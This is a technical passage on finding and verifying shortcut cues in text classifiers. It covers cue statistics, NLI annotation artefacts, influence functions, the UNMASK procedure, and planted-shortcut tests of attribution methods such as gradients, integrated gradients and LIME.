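A developer has to suspect "I wanted to" before testing it with edits, and the heatmap of the example review highlighted "hate" instead. Training data is a good place to look for other candidates. If a phrase appears much more often with one label than with the other, the classifier could have learned that association. The developer has to run the model to find out whether it did.

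### Counting cues and labels

Suppose a training set has 5,000 negative and 5,000 positive reviews, with these invented counts:

| Cue | Negative reviews | Positive reviews | Share negative | Odds ratio | PMI with "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hate" | 400 | 100 | 80% | 4.26 | 0.47 |
| "wanted" | 900 | 800 | 53% | 1.15 | 0.06 |
| "I wanted to" | 120 | 40 | 75% | 3.05 | 0.41 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a label with and without the cue. For "I wanted to", it is

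(120/40) ÷ (4,880/4,960) = 3.05

A value of 1 means that the cue and the label are unrelated. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI = log [p(cue and label) / (p(cue) × p(label))]

For the phrase, this is log [0.012 / (0.016 × 0.5)] = 0.41, and a value of 0 means no association.

A program that counted single words would find "hate" but miss "wanted", although the phrase "I wanted to" is a fairly strong sign of a negative review. The counts also can't explain the misclassified review, because "hate" and "I wanted to" are both associated with the label that the model wrongly chose.

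Smoothing the counts can hide rare phrases. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, added 100 to the counts before calculating PMI, which keeps uncommon words from dominating the list. Doing the same here would raise the phrase's counts from 120 and 40 to 220 and 140 and lower its negative share from 75% to 61%.

### Annotation artefacts in NLI

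Gururangan and colleagues studied annotation artefacts, which are patterns that come from the way people write training examples. For SNLI, a large NLI data set, crowd workers read an image caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. An easy way to write a false sentence is to negate something, and "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. The instructions probably had an effect too. Their example of a true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most closely associated with entailment.

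Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, calculated the share of each word's occurrences that had a given label. Of the SNLI sentences they counted, all 52 with "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 with "sleeping". Someone who is asleep can't be doing most activities, so "sleeping" contradicts almost any caption that describes one.

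Some artefacts, such as sentence length, are not words, so a heatmap that colours tokens cannot mark them. Gururangan and colleagues found that about half of the SNLI sentences with at least 12 tokens were neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

To measure how much these patterns reveal together, both groups trained classifiers on only the second sentence of each pair. Such a classifier is called a partial-input baseline. Nobody could tell whether the second sentence follows from the first without reading the first, so accuracy should be close to that of always choosing the most common label, about 35%. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier reached 67.0% on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI. Poliak and colleagues used a different network and got 69.0% and about 55%.

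Poliak and colleagues tested ten data sets, and on six of them their partial-input classifier did better than always choosing the most common label. High accuracy did not always come from an artefact. In one data set, the classifier could label "Experts were sentient" true and "The campaign was sentient" false because it had learned some knowledge of the world about experts and campaigns. That knowledge is not an artefact, even if the task's designers wanted the model to use the first sentence.

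In another data set, the cue seems to have been bad grammar. A program had created false sentences by replacing words, which often produced nonsense such as "That is the road the system works". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 sentences by hand. Among sentences whose correct label was "entailed", 88% of those the classifier got right were grammatical, compared with 68% of those it got wrong. Among the "not entailed" sentences, the figures were 20% and 38%. So among sentences with the same correct label, the classifier chose "entailed" more often for the grammatical ones. This is better evidence that it relied on grammar than a correlation between grammar and the correct label would be, though something else about the ungrammatical sentences could be responsible.

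### Why an available cue may go unused

A partial-input classifier has to use artefacts because it has nothing better. A classifier that receives both sentences has a choice.

Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their partial-input classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. They then tested three networks that received both sentences. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI pairs from the same genres as the training data, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts.

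The gap is weaker evidence of reliance on artefacts than it looks. The hard pairs are by definition the ones the partial-input classifier got wrong, so DIIN would have scored 0% on them if it had made the same predictions. It scored 72.7%, which shows that it also used other information, very probably the first sentence. Some reliance on artefacts would explain the gap, but the hard pairs may also be more difficult for other reasons, for instance because more of them have doubtful labels.

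Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore context by editing examples that a partial-input classifier had labelled correctly. They changed the context so that a different label became correct, but left the part containing the artefact unchanged. A model relying only on that part would have kept its old answer. They found that RoBERTa could use the changed context and override a strong cue in the rest of the input.

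*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this approach to more tasks and data sets, and found that models with access to the full input sometimes did rely on the partial-input cues, depending on the task and the data. A developer therefore can't assume either that a model uses an artefact or that it has learned to avoid it.

### Finding the training examples behind a prediction

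Influence functions estimate how a particular prediction would change if a training example counted slightly more or less, without retraining the model for each example.

Let θ be the model's weights and L the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to a label. Giving training example i slightly more weight would change the trained weights at the rate

dθ/dεᵢ = −H⁻¹ ∇L(example i)

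Here εᵢ is the extra weight, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes its curvature. Multiplying this rate by the loss gradient for the test text gives the change in the test loss. With the sign reversed, so that a positive score means support, the influence is

influence of i = ∇L(test text) · H⁻¹ ∇L(example i)

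The test loss uses the label the model predicted, even if that label is wrong. A positive score means that removing the training example should make the model less confident in its prediction, and a negative score means that removing it should make the model more confident.

This estimate has a firm mathematical basis only if the loss has a single valley and training reaches the bottom of it, and neither is true of BERT. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, therefore checked it by retraining. They trained BERT on 10,000 examples from SST-2 and on 10,000 from MNLI, with the neutral and contradiction labels merged into one. They then removed 10% of the training examples, retrained the model and measured the average change in confidence, in percent:

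| Training examples removed | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive | −6.00 | −11.62 |
| Most opposed | +0.17 | +2.01 |
| Influence near zero | −1.30 | +1.01 |
| Random | −1.67 | +0.13 |

Removing the supportive examples lowered the model's confidence much more than removing random ones, so the scores contain information about the model. But the test removed 1,000 examples at a time, and a developer will usually read only the top five or ten. The order within that short list could be quite wrong without affecting these results. The method was also slow, taking about ten minutes on one graphics card to score 10,000 training examples for one test text, even though Han and colleagues had kept 8 of BERT's 12 layers fixed to save computation.

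### Influence functions compared with heatmaps

Han and colleagues also tested whether influence functions agree with gradient-times-input heatmaps. They deleted one token from each test text and checked how many of the text's most influential training examples (the top 0.1%) stayed the same. On sentiment, 65.2% stayed the same when they deleted the token with the most positive heatmap score, compared with 84.2% when they deleted one with a middling score. This difference is expected if both methods identify what the prediction depends on.

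On NLI, deleting the most positive token left 46.0% of the list unchanged, compared with 33.0% for the most negative token and 79.3% for a middling one. The heatmap therefore did pick out tokens that affected the influence scores. Han and colleagues conclude that the two methods disagree on this task, but the disagreement is mainly over which tokens supported the prediction and which opposed it.

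Influential training examples can show a pattern spread across several words. In one test pair from HANS, a dataset where the first sentence contains every word of the second, the model correctly predicted that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". Among the training pairs that most supported this prediction, one consisted of "Because you're having fun" twice, and another paired "Do it now, think 'bout it later" with "Don't think about it now, just do it". The two sentences in each pair share most of their words, so the model may have based its correct answer on word overlap rather than on the grammar of the passive.

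The same method could show that the model is responding to a familiar construction in the example review. Suppose the training reviews that most support the wrong label "negative" include "I wanted to love this film" and "I wanted to like it more than I did", and none contains "hate". Their shared opening, "I wanted to", would then be a more likely cause of the error than "hate". If the list instead contained reviews such as "I hate everything about it", "hate" would be the more likely cause.

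The developer should compare the list with the whole training set. In the invented counts, "I wanted to" appears in 120 of 5,000 negative reviews, or 2.4%. If it appears in 30 of the 100 most supportive reviews, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. But those reviews may also share a disappointed tone or a similar length, and the model may be responding to that. The developer therefore still needs to replace "wanted" in the test review, as in the earlier edits.

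Han and colleagues describe an artefact's presence among the most influential examples as a necessary but not sufficient sign that the model relies on it. It may not even be necessary, because BERT could have learned to associate a phrase with disappointment during pretraining, before it was trained on any labelled reviews, and influence scores for those reviews might not reveal that.

The influence scores also suggest that a model's reliance on word overlap varies between texts. For each test pair, Han and colleagues plotted the training examples' influence against their word overlap and fitted a curve. The curve's quadratic coefficient is positive if overlap is highest among the most supportive and the most opposed examples. It averaged about 0.0033 for HANS pairs but only 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, so a model may rely on overlap much less in ordinary text than in a test built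 around it. When Han and colleagues inserted "did not" into the second sentence of HANS pairs, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while the coefficient for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. This suggests that a second cue can partly displace the first.

### From correlation to reliance with UNMASK

UNMASK has five steps, starting with patterns in the data and ending with edits that test the model. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for MNLI, each trained three times.

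1. **Propose patterns as code.** The language model GPT-4o reads small batches of training pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns. Each comes with a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. For MNLI, this produced 625 candidates from 5,000 pairs, and 172 remained after the program had removed duplicates and faulty code.
2. **Test the correlation twice.** The program looks for patterns that are significantly associated with a label and have an odds ratio of at least 1.5. It then repeats the test on pairs it had set aside. It ranks the survivors by odds ratio, frequency and how well they predict the label, and keeps ten.
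3. **Screen on counter-examples.** These are pairs in which the pattern is present but points to the wrong label, such as a neutral pair with "never" in the second sentence. A pattern passes if the model predicts the associated label more often for these pairs than for pairs without the pattern.
4. **Edit the pattern out.** GPT-4o rewrites the pair so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The code checks the first condition. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the other by labelling the new pair without seeing the intended label.
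5. **Measure the effect.** For each edited pair, the program calculates

Δp = p(associated label for the edited pair) − p(associated label for the original pair)

A pattern counts as verified if the average Δp is below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

All ten MNLI patterns passed the screening for both models, but the edits verified only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The screening can mislead because pairs with misleading cues may be difficult for other reasons. Six of the ten patterns appear here, with the average change in percentage points:

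| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average Δp | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Verified | Verified |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Verified | Verified |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Verified | Verified |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Verified | Not verified |
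| "And" or "but" first, "never" or "always" second | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | Verified | Not verified |
| "Always" or "every" first, "never" or "no" second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not verified | Not verified |

Ravuru and Srivastava's introduction gives an odds ratio of 2.86 for "never", but their results give that figure for a list of 21 negation words. Of the nine verified patterns, three are versions of word overlap, five involve negations or absolutes, and one is about length, so they are not nine independent shortcuts.

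Ravuru and Srivastava cite the pattern with an odds ratio of 10.01 as evidence that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee reliance. The general point is right, but this pattern is a poor example of it. Its average change of −7.4 points is larger than that of a pattern they verified for BERT, and it failed the t-test because there were only 27 pairs. Combining the average with the t-statistic from one BERT run gives a 95% interval of roughly −17 to +2 points, so the effect could be large or zero. They calculate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. RoBERTa's result for another pattern, "is" or "was" in the first sentence with "no" or "none" in the second, is more convincing because it had 78 pairs and a t-statistic of only −0.11 in the run they report.

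Edits that change the correct label can also distort the results. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and judged that 94 had kept the correct label (45 of the 50 for NLI and 49 of the 50 for toxic comments). If the model correctly responded to each of the five NLI errors with a drop of 80 points, the average across the 50 would fall by 8 points, as much as the effect of negation words. The actual distortion is probably smaller, because the reviewer described these five as borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely".

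An edit can also leave the cue in place by replacing one negation word with another. In one pair about temples in Nepal, the second sentence said that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" may take the pagoda form. GPT-4o changed this to say that they "cannot" use it. The code accepted the edit because "cannot" is not among the 21 words on its list. If BERT responds to negation in general, such edits will make its reliance on the cue look weaker than it is.

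### Why sentiment words showed no effect

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same procedure on BERT classifiers for SST-2 and IMDB. It found ten patterns in each data set, nearly all of them lists of sentiment words such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". The patterns' average odds ratio was about 5 in each data set. Only five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB occurred often enough to test with edits, and none was verified. The average change was −0.26 percentage points on SST-2 and −0.67 on IMDB.

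They offer two explanations that don't fit together well. In the main text, they say they expected this result because sentiment words express a review's label, so they are not misleading cues. In the appendix, they say the models have learned to ignore these correlations. But a legitimate cue can still affect the output, and a sentiment classifier that ignored words like "excellent" would be very odd. Ross and colleagues generated edits to turn predictions positive, and those edits used "excellent" disproportionately.

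A more likely explanation is that the edits replaced one sentiment word with another. Suppose a classifier gives "a terrible, lifeless film" a score of 4.0 for "negative" before the sigmoid:

| Text | Score | Probability of "negative" | Δp in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| a **terrible**, lifeless film | 4.0 | 0.982 | |
| a **dreadful**, lifeless film | 3.8 | 0.978 | −0.4 |
| a **recent**, lifeless film | 1.5 | 0.818 | −16.4 |

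Both edits remove "terrible" and leave the correct label unchanged. The first has almost no effect because "dreadful" also conveys negative sentiment, while the second shows that the classifier relies heavily on "terrible". The average can therefore be near zero even if the classifier relies strongly on sentiment words.

The instructions to GPT-4o forbade replacing a pattern with synonyms, but they also required the text to keep its label. In a short review, the simplest way to do that is to express the same opinion in different words. The "cannot" edit shows that a forbidden kind of replacement could get through. None of the 100 edits the reviewer checked came from the sentiment data, so how often this happened is unknown.

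In long IMDB reviews, deleting a word that the model relies on could also leave the probability almost unchanged, because the remaining words of praise may keep it close to 1 (saturation). Measuring the change before the sigmoid would help, as would replacing sentiment words with neutral ones instead of deleting them. The sentiment results also come from one training run of one model. They are weak evidence that BERT ignores these words and don't support the claim that a heatmap highlighting "excellent" is wrong.

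### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. People had also marked whether each comment mentioned any of eight groups. Without using those marks, UNMASK found ten patterns associated with the toxic label. Six of them contained names for groups and together covered six of the eight: Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, white and LGBTQ. It missed male and female. The edits verified all ten patterns for both BERT and RoBERTa, with much larger changes than on MNLI. The table gives the average change in the probability of "toxic", in percentage points, from one training run:

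| Pattern | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 | −47.8 |
| Sexual orientation terms | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 |
| Derogatory terms such as "idiot" | −66.8 | −65.6 |

The first row can include the effects of other patterns as well as religious words. When a comment contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, and the full change in probability counted towards each one. For example, if a comment mentions Muslims and calls someone an idiot, the edit may remove both words, and the fall in probability appears under both religious keywords and derogatory terms. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge this and describe Δp as an upper limit on what each pattern contributes, but it is an upper limit only if the edit's other changes don't raise the probability.

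A stricter test on BERT removed one pattern and kept the others. Nine of the ten patterns still passed, but interjections did not (p = 0.068). This is good evidence that mentioning a group made BERT more likely to label a comment toxic, though the size of the effect remains uncertain.

The result for derogatory terms undermines the explanation given for the sentiment results. Calling someone an idiot is part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "excellent" is part of what makes a review positive. If edits targeting sentiment words had no effect because those words legitimately express the label, edits targeting derogatory terms should have had no effect either, yet they had the largest. Perhaps GPT-4o could keep a comment toxic without insults, in a form that BERT didn't recognise, but could not keep a review positive without words of praise. UNMASK measures whether an edit affects the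 model, but a person still has to decide whether the model should use the cue.

A model's reliance on a group name also doesn't explain every error on comments about that group. BERT's accuracy was about 93% overall but only 59% in its worst group, toxic comments mentioning Christians. The model's errors there were to label these comments as harmless. A model that treats the word "Christian" as a sign of toxicity should make fewer such errors, so something else must have outweighed the word.

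Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that their edits can't hold every other property of a text fixed, and that their method can find only patterns that a line of code can detect, which excludes most differences of topic and style. Code can easily detect "I wanted to", so a developer who already suspects the phrase could skip the search and start with the counter-examples, which are positive reviews that contain it. The edits should then change the phrase without changing "hate" or the ending.

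## Testing explanation methods on shortcuts planted on purpose

Edits and training data can show that a classifier relies on a cue, but not how often a heatmap would have revealed it. To measure that, researchers need a model whose cue they already know, and the most direct way to get one is to plant the cue. They insert a meaningless token into some of the training texts, make the label depend on it, and confirm that the model has learned the rule. If an attribution method then gives the token a low score, the method is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this approach as valuable because researchers know what the model relies on, which they can't learn from words that people have marked as important.

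### Planting a shortcut and confirming that the model uses it

Bastings and colleagues tested four families of attribution methods in this way. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut and the tokens that will represent it.
2. Copy some of the real texts, insert the tokens, give each copy the label that the shortcut prescribes, and add the copies to the training data. Build a separate test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
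3. Train one model on the mixed data and another, of the same architecture, on the original data. Both should do about equally well on the original test set.
4. Check that the first model relies on the shortcut.
5. Compute heatmaps for that model with each method.
6. Compare the highest-scoring tokens with the planted ones.

They used three types of shortcut:

- Single token: the presence of one token determines the label.
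- Token in context: that token determines the label only if a second special token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: two tokens determine the label by their order.

The last two types imitate natural shortcuts such as "3 out of 10". For the ordered pair, Bastings and colleagues added the invented words "zeroa" and "onea" to BERT's vocabulary. "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" is labeled negative because "zeroa" comes first. "A charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its original positive label, since one token alone has no effect. The training data included texts with only one of the tokens, so the model could not treat either token alone as a sign of a label.

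Planting a cue does not guarantee that the model will use it. Adebayo and others (2020) put dogs and birds on backgrounds that perfectly matched the label, and assumed that a correct heatmap would highlight only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on those pictures and found that it could also do well on the animals alone, so that assumption was wrong.

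Bastings and colleagues guard against this with two checks on the test set in which every text contains the shortcut. The model trained on the mixed data should score close to 100%, and the model trained on the original data should score 50%, which is chance level. The first check is not enough on its own. If the researchers had planted the negative cue only in reviews that were already negative, an ordinary sentiment classifier would have scored about 93% without using the cue. A score of 50% on the second check shows that the rest of the text does not help to predict the label.

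Both checks succeeded. Across nine combinations of data set and shortcut, BERT models trained with the shortcut reached at least 99.7% accuracy and LSTMs at least 99.8%, while every model trained without it scored 50%. Accuracy on the original test sets fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average. In some test texts, the planted label matched the review's real sentiment, so words such as "charming" could also have supported the prediction. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test on texts where the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

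### Precision at k and mean rank

Bastings and colleagues score each method in two ways. Let k be the number of planted tokens in a text:

precision at k = (planted tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens) / k

They average this over all the test texts. The other measure, mean rank, is the average position of the lowest-ranked planted token, which is how far down the list a developer has to read to find the whole shortcut.

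Suppose a text contains two planted tokens, and one method ranks them 1st and 9th. Only one is in the top two, so its precision is 0.5, and its rank is 9. A second method ranks them 3rd and 4th, so its precision is 0 and its rank is 4. The first method has better precision, but a developer who reads the top five words would find the complete shortcut only with the second.

### Results for BERT and the LSTM

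The data sets were SST-2, IMDB and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three. Here, integrated gradients and LIME explain the score before the sigmoid, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

| Model | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
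| BERT | Gradient, averaged | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.28–0.79 | 0.27–0.47 | 0.14–0.27 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
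| LSTM | Gradient norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

For BERT, the gradient norm found nearly all the planted tokens, with a precision of 0.87 to 1.00, while gradient times input scored 0.29 to 0.59. For the LSTM, gradient times input did better than the gradient norm. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry information past each layer unchanged, but they did not test this.

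A method that reliably finds a single planted token can still fail when the shortcut involves two. Gradient times input always ranked the LSTM's single planted token first, but its precision fell to 0.35 on IMDB when the label depended on a token in context. The gradient norm's precision was about 0.5 on the LSTM's two-token shortcuts, which could mean that it found both tokens in half of the texts or one token in all of them. The ranks suggest that it often found just one. In the toxicity data, a developer would have had to read 26 tokens on average to find both parts of the token-in-context shortcut. If the cue in the example review is "I wanted to", a method like this might highlight only "wanted".

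All of these figures come from one training run per model. Runs of BERT can differ considerably, so small differences between methods are not reliable, but the gap between 0.99 and 0.41 for two ways of summarising the same gradients is too large to ignore.

### Settings that change the verdict

The results for integrated gradients depended on its baseline. On the single-token shortcut in IMDB, it ranked the planted token first in 59% of texts with a zero baseline and in 99% with a mask baseline. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 rarely made a noticeable difference. The choice of output to explain mattered more than the number of steps. With the mask baseline, explaining the probability instead of the score before the sigmoid lowered precision on single tokens in the toxicity data from 0.69 to 0.28.

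Some later work still uses the settings that did badly. *DBR* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce language models' reliance on shortcuts, applies integrated gradients to the probability with a zero baseline and treats the highest-scoring tokens as shortcuts. In BERT, that configuration missed the planted tokens about half the time. *DBR* also defines shortcuts too broadly, because the highest-scoring word may be a legitimate cue such as "excellent".

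LIME's results also depend on its settings. Increasing the number of altered copies from 100 to 1,000 raised its precision on BERT's ordered pairs in IMDB from 0.44 to 0.70. Replacing words with BERT's token for unknown words usually worked better than replacing them with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues think this is because the unknown-word token, unlike the mask token, appears while BERT is being trained on the classification task.

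Averaging the gradient is the clearest case of a bad setting. Suppose the slopes for four numbers in a planted token's embedding are 3, −3, 2 and −2. Their average is 0, but their norm is about 5.1. If an ordinary word has slopes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, its average is 0.1 and its norm is 0.24. Averaging therefore ranks the ordinary word above the planted token.

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) chose the average in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* because it can be positive or negative, so it seems to separate words that support the label from words that oppose it. They cite Atanasova and colleagues as evidence that it works. However, averaging the products in gradient times input did no better than chance in two of the three deletion tests that Atanasova and colleagues ran on BERT.

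In experiments by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, averaged gradients ranked a single token planted in SST-2 first in only 12% to 13% of cases, according to Bastings and colleagues. Gradients can find this simple shortcut, since the gradient norm found it 99% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute the low result to the averaging, which probably explains much of the gap. But their own averaged gradients scored 0.41 to 0.43 on the same kind of test, so some other difference between the experiments must explain the rest.

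The sign of the average also seems to carry little information in BERT. On single tokens in the toxicity data, the averaged gradient ranked the planted token first in 41% of texts (a precision of 0.41). The token's mean rank across all texts was 48, so its average rank in the other 59% must have been about 81. One would expect this if the token had a large score that was positive in some texts and negative in others.

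BERT's design may explain this. One of its first operations, layer normalisation, subtracts from each embedding the mean of its numbers. Adding the same amount to every number in an embedding therefore does not change the output, so the slopes for each token must add up to zero if one calculates them before this operation. Their average would then consist of rounding errors, and its sign would be meaningless.

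### Forcing a model to use the planted cue

Zhou and colleagues use a stricter way to ensure that a model relies on the planted cue. They first keep each original label with probability r and reverse it otherwise. A model that ignores the planted cue can then expect an accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the original content is useless, so a model can do better than chance only by using the cue. The researchers then add up the absolute scores inside the region that the cue may change and divide by the total for the whole input. If a model is nearly perfect, this share should be close to 100%.

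One study tested five attribution methods on images of bird species that are easy to confuse. The planted cues were watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes in brightness or hue. In 70 of 100 training runs, the model exceeded 95% accuracy. SHAP did best on these models, but on average only 69% of its attribution score fell in the region with the planted cue. That region covered 40% of the image, so random scores would have averaged 40%.

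The methods generally detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, though a model can use either. If a model labels watermarked images positive, the lack of a watermark is its reason for labelling other images negative. Similarly, a text classifier that associates "I wanted to" with negative reviews might label a review positive partly because the phrase is missing. A heatmap cannot show this because it colours only the words in the review.

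For their text experiments, Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. An LSTM with an attention mechanism, which gives each position in the text a weight before combining them, learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy. Articles received only 8.6% of the total weight, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words, even though people often read such weights as an explanation.

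These weights may still correctly describe one step in the computation. The LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words before the model applies the weights, so a high weight on "beer" can pass on information about the "the" in front of it. It is therefore a mistake to treat the weight of a position as the importance of the word there.

In another version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average over 11 training runs. The uninformative articles received 12.6% (calculated from the other shares), so a developer could not have told from the weights which half mattered.

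Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, in which one part of the network selects some words and another part classifies the text using only those. In the first experiment, the models were set to select between 7% and 15% of the words. Those set to select few words chose mostly articles, and those set to select more found nearly all the articles along with some other words. The exception was one faulty model that tended to select the opening words of a review. In the version where articles were useless, the models often still selected them, especially when trained by reinforcement learning. This design reduces the risk of a miss because unselected words never reach the classifier. It does not prevent false alarms, because the classifier can ignore some of the words it receives.

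### Randomising the model instead of planting a cue

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests that require no planted cue. In the first, they replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmap after each step. A heatmap that stays the same cannot explain what the model has learned. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network.

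Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap with random weights as with learned ones. Adebayo and colleagues compare it to an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a model.

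With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores no longer matched those in the original heatmap. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input. Someone who looked only at the strength of the colours could have mistaken a heatmap of a largely random network for a real explanation.

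*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images influenced these results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a heatmap of a trained network should highlight it, and a heatmap of a random network may too. The two can look alike even if the method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct heatmap would look different. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete. In another, each image combined two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation produced clearly different heatmaps for trained and random networks, and it highlighted the relevant object.

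Yona and Greenfeld's experiments show that failing the check on one task is not enough to reject a method for every task. Guided backpropagation is still unsafe to use on the original images, where its output hardly depended on what the network had learned. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a useful explanation must depend on the model, but they think the check is too weak to choose between methods.

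A method can pass the check and still be wrong. Suppose a method calculates faithful scores for the example review but then assigns each score to the next word. The scores would still change when the weights change, so the method would pass despite highlighting the wrong words. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) overlooks this limit when it treats a large change after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones its model uses. The check can detect a method whose scores don't depend on the model, but a planted cue is needed to test whether the scores are on the right words.

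### Conspicuous cues and false alarms

In a fair test, an explanation method should assign high importance to a planted cue when the model relies on it and little importance when the model does not. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, examined this with pictures of cats and dogs and three kinds of training data. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, so it was unrelated to the label. The third had no watermarks.

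The researchers confirmed that the training data affected the models. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen dog picture a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat picture. For models trained with the informative watermark, AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test pictures where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Models trained with the uninformative watermark did not show this drop.

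The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. All five attribution methods gave the watermark's area roughly twice the average importance when a watermark was present and about the average when it was not. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The heatmaps gave the watermark the most importance for models trained without watermarks.

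These are not all false alarms. A model may respond to a watermark that carries no information, for instance by using it to work out what the picture underneath looks like. The models trained without watermarks also did somewhat worse on pictures that had them, so the watermark affected their output, and a faithful heatmap could show this. The result is still a serious problem for anyone looking for shortcuts, because the heatmaps differed little between a model that had learned to associate the watermark with dogs and one that had not.

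Clark and colleagues attribute the scores mainly to how conspicuous the watermark is. When they reversed the colour encoding, giving dark pixels high values and bright pixels low ones, two of the five methods gave the watermarked area less importance than before the watermark was added, and integrated gradients did so for two of the three kinds of model. The pictures looked the same, and the models performed about as well as before. But Clark and colleagues used absolute scores, which removed the plus and minus signs that had distinguished trained from random networks in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments.

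These figures do not apply directly to text, because words have no brightness. A similar effect could still occur, because gradient times input can give a token a high score when its embedding has unusually large values, even if the slopes are small. An invented word such as "zeroa" may well have an unusual embedding. The precision figures of Bastings and colleagues come from models that had learned the shortcut, so they show when a method misses a shortcut but not when it flags one the model doesn't use. The model trained on the original data, already part of the protocol, is a suitable control for this. If a method also ranks "zeroa" first in that model, and replacing the token barely changes the output, its success on the other model is much less impressive.

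### Planted cues in larger language models

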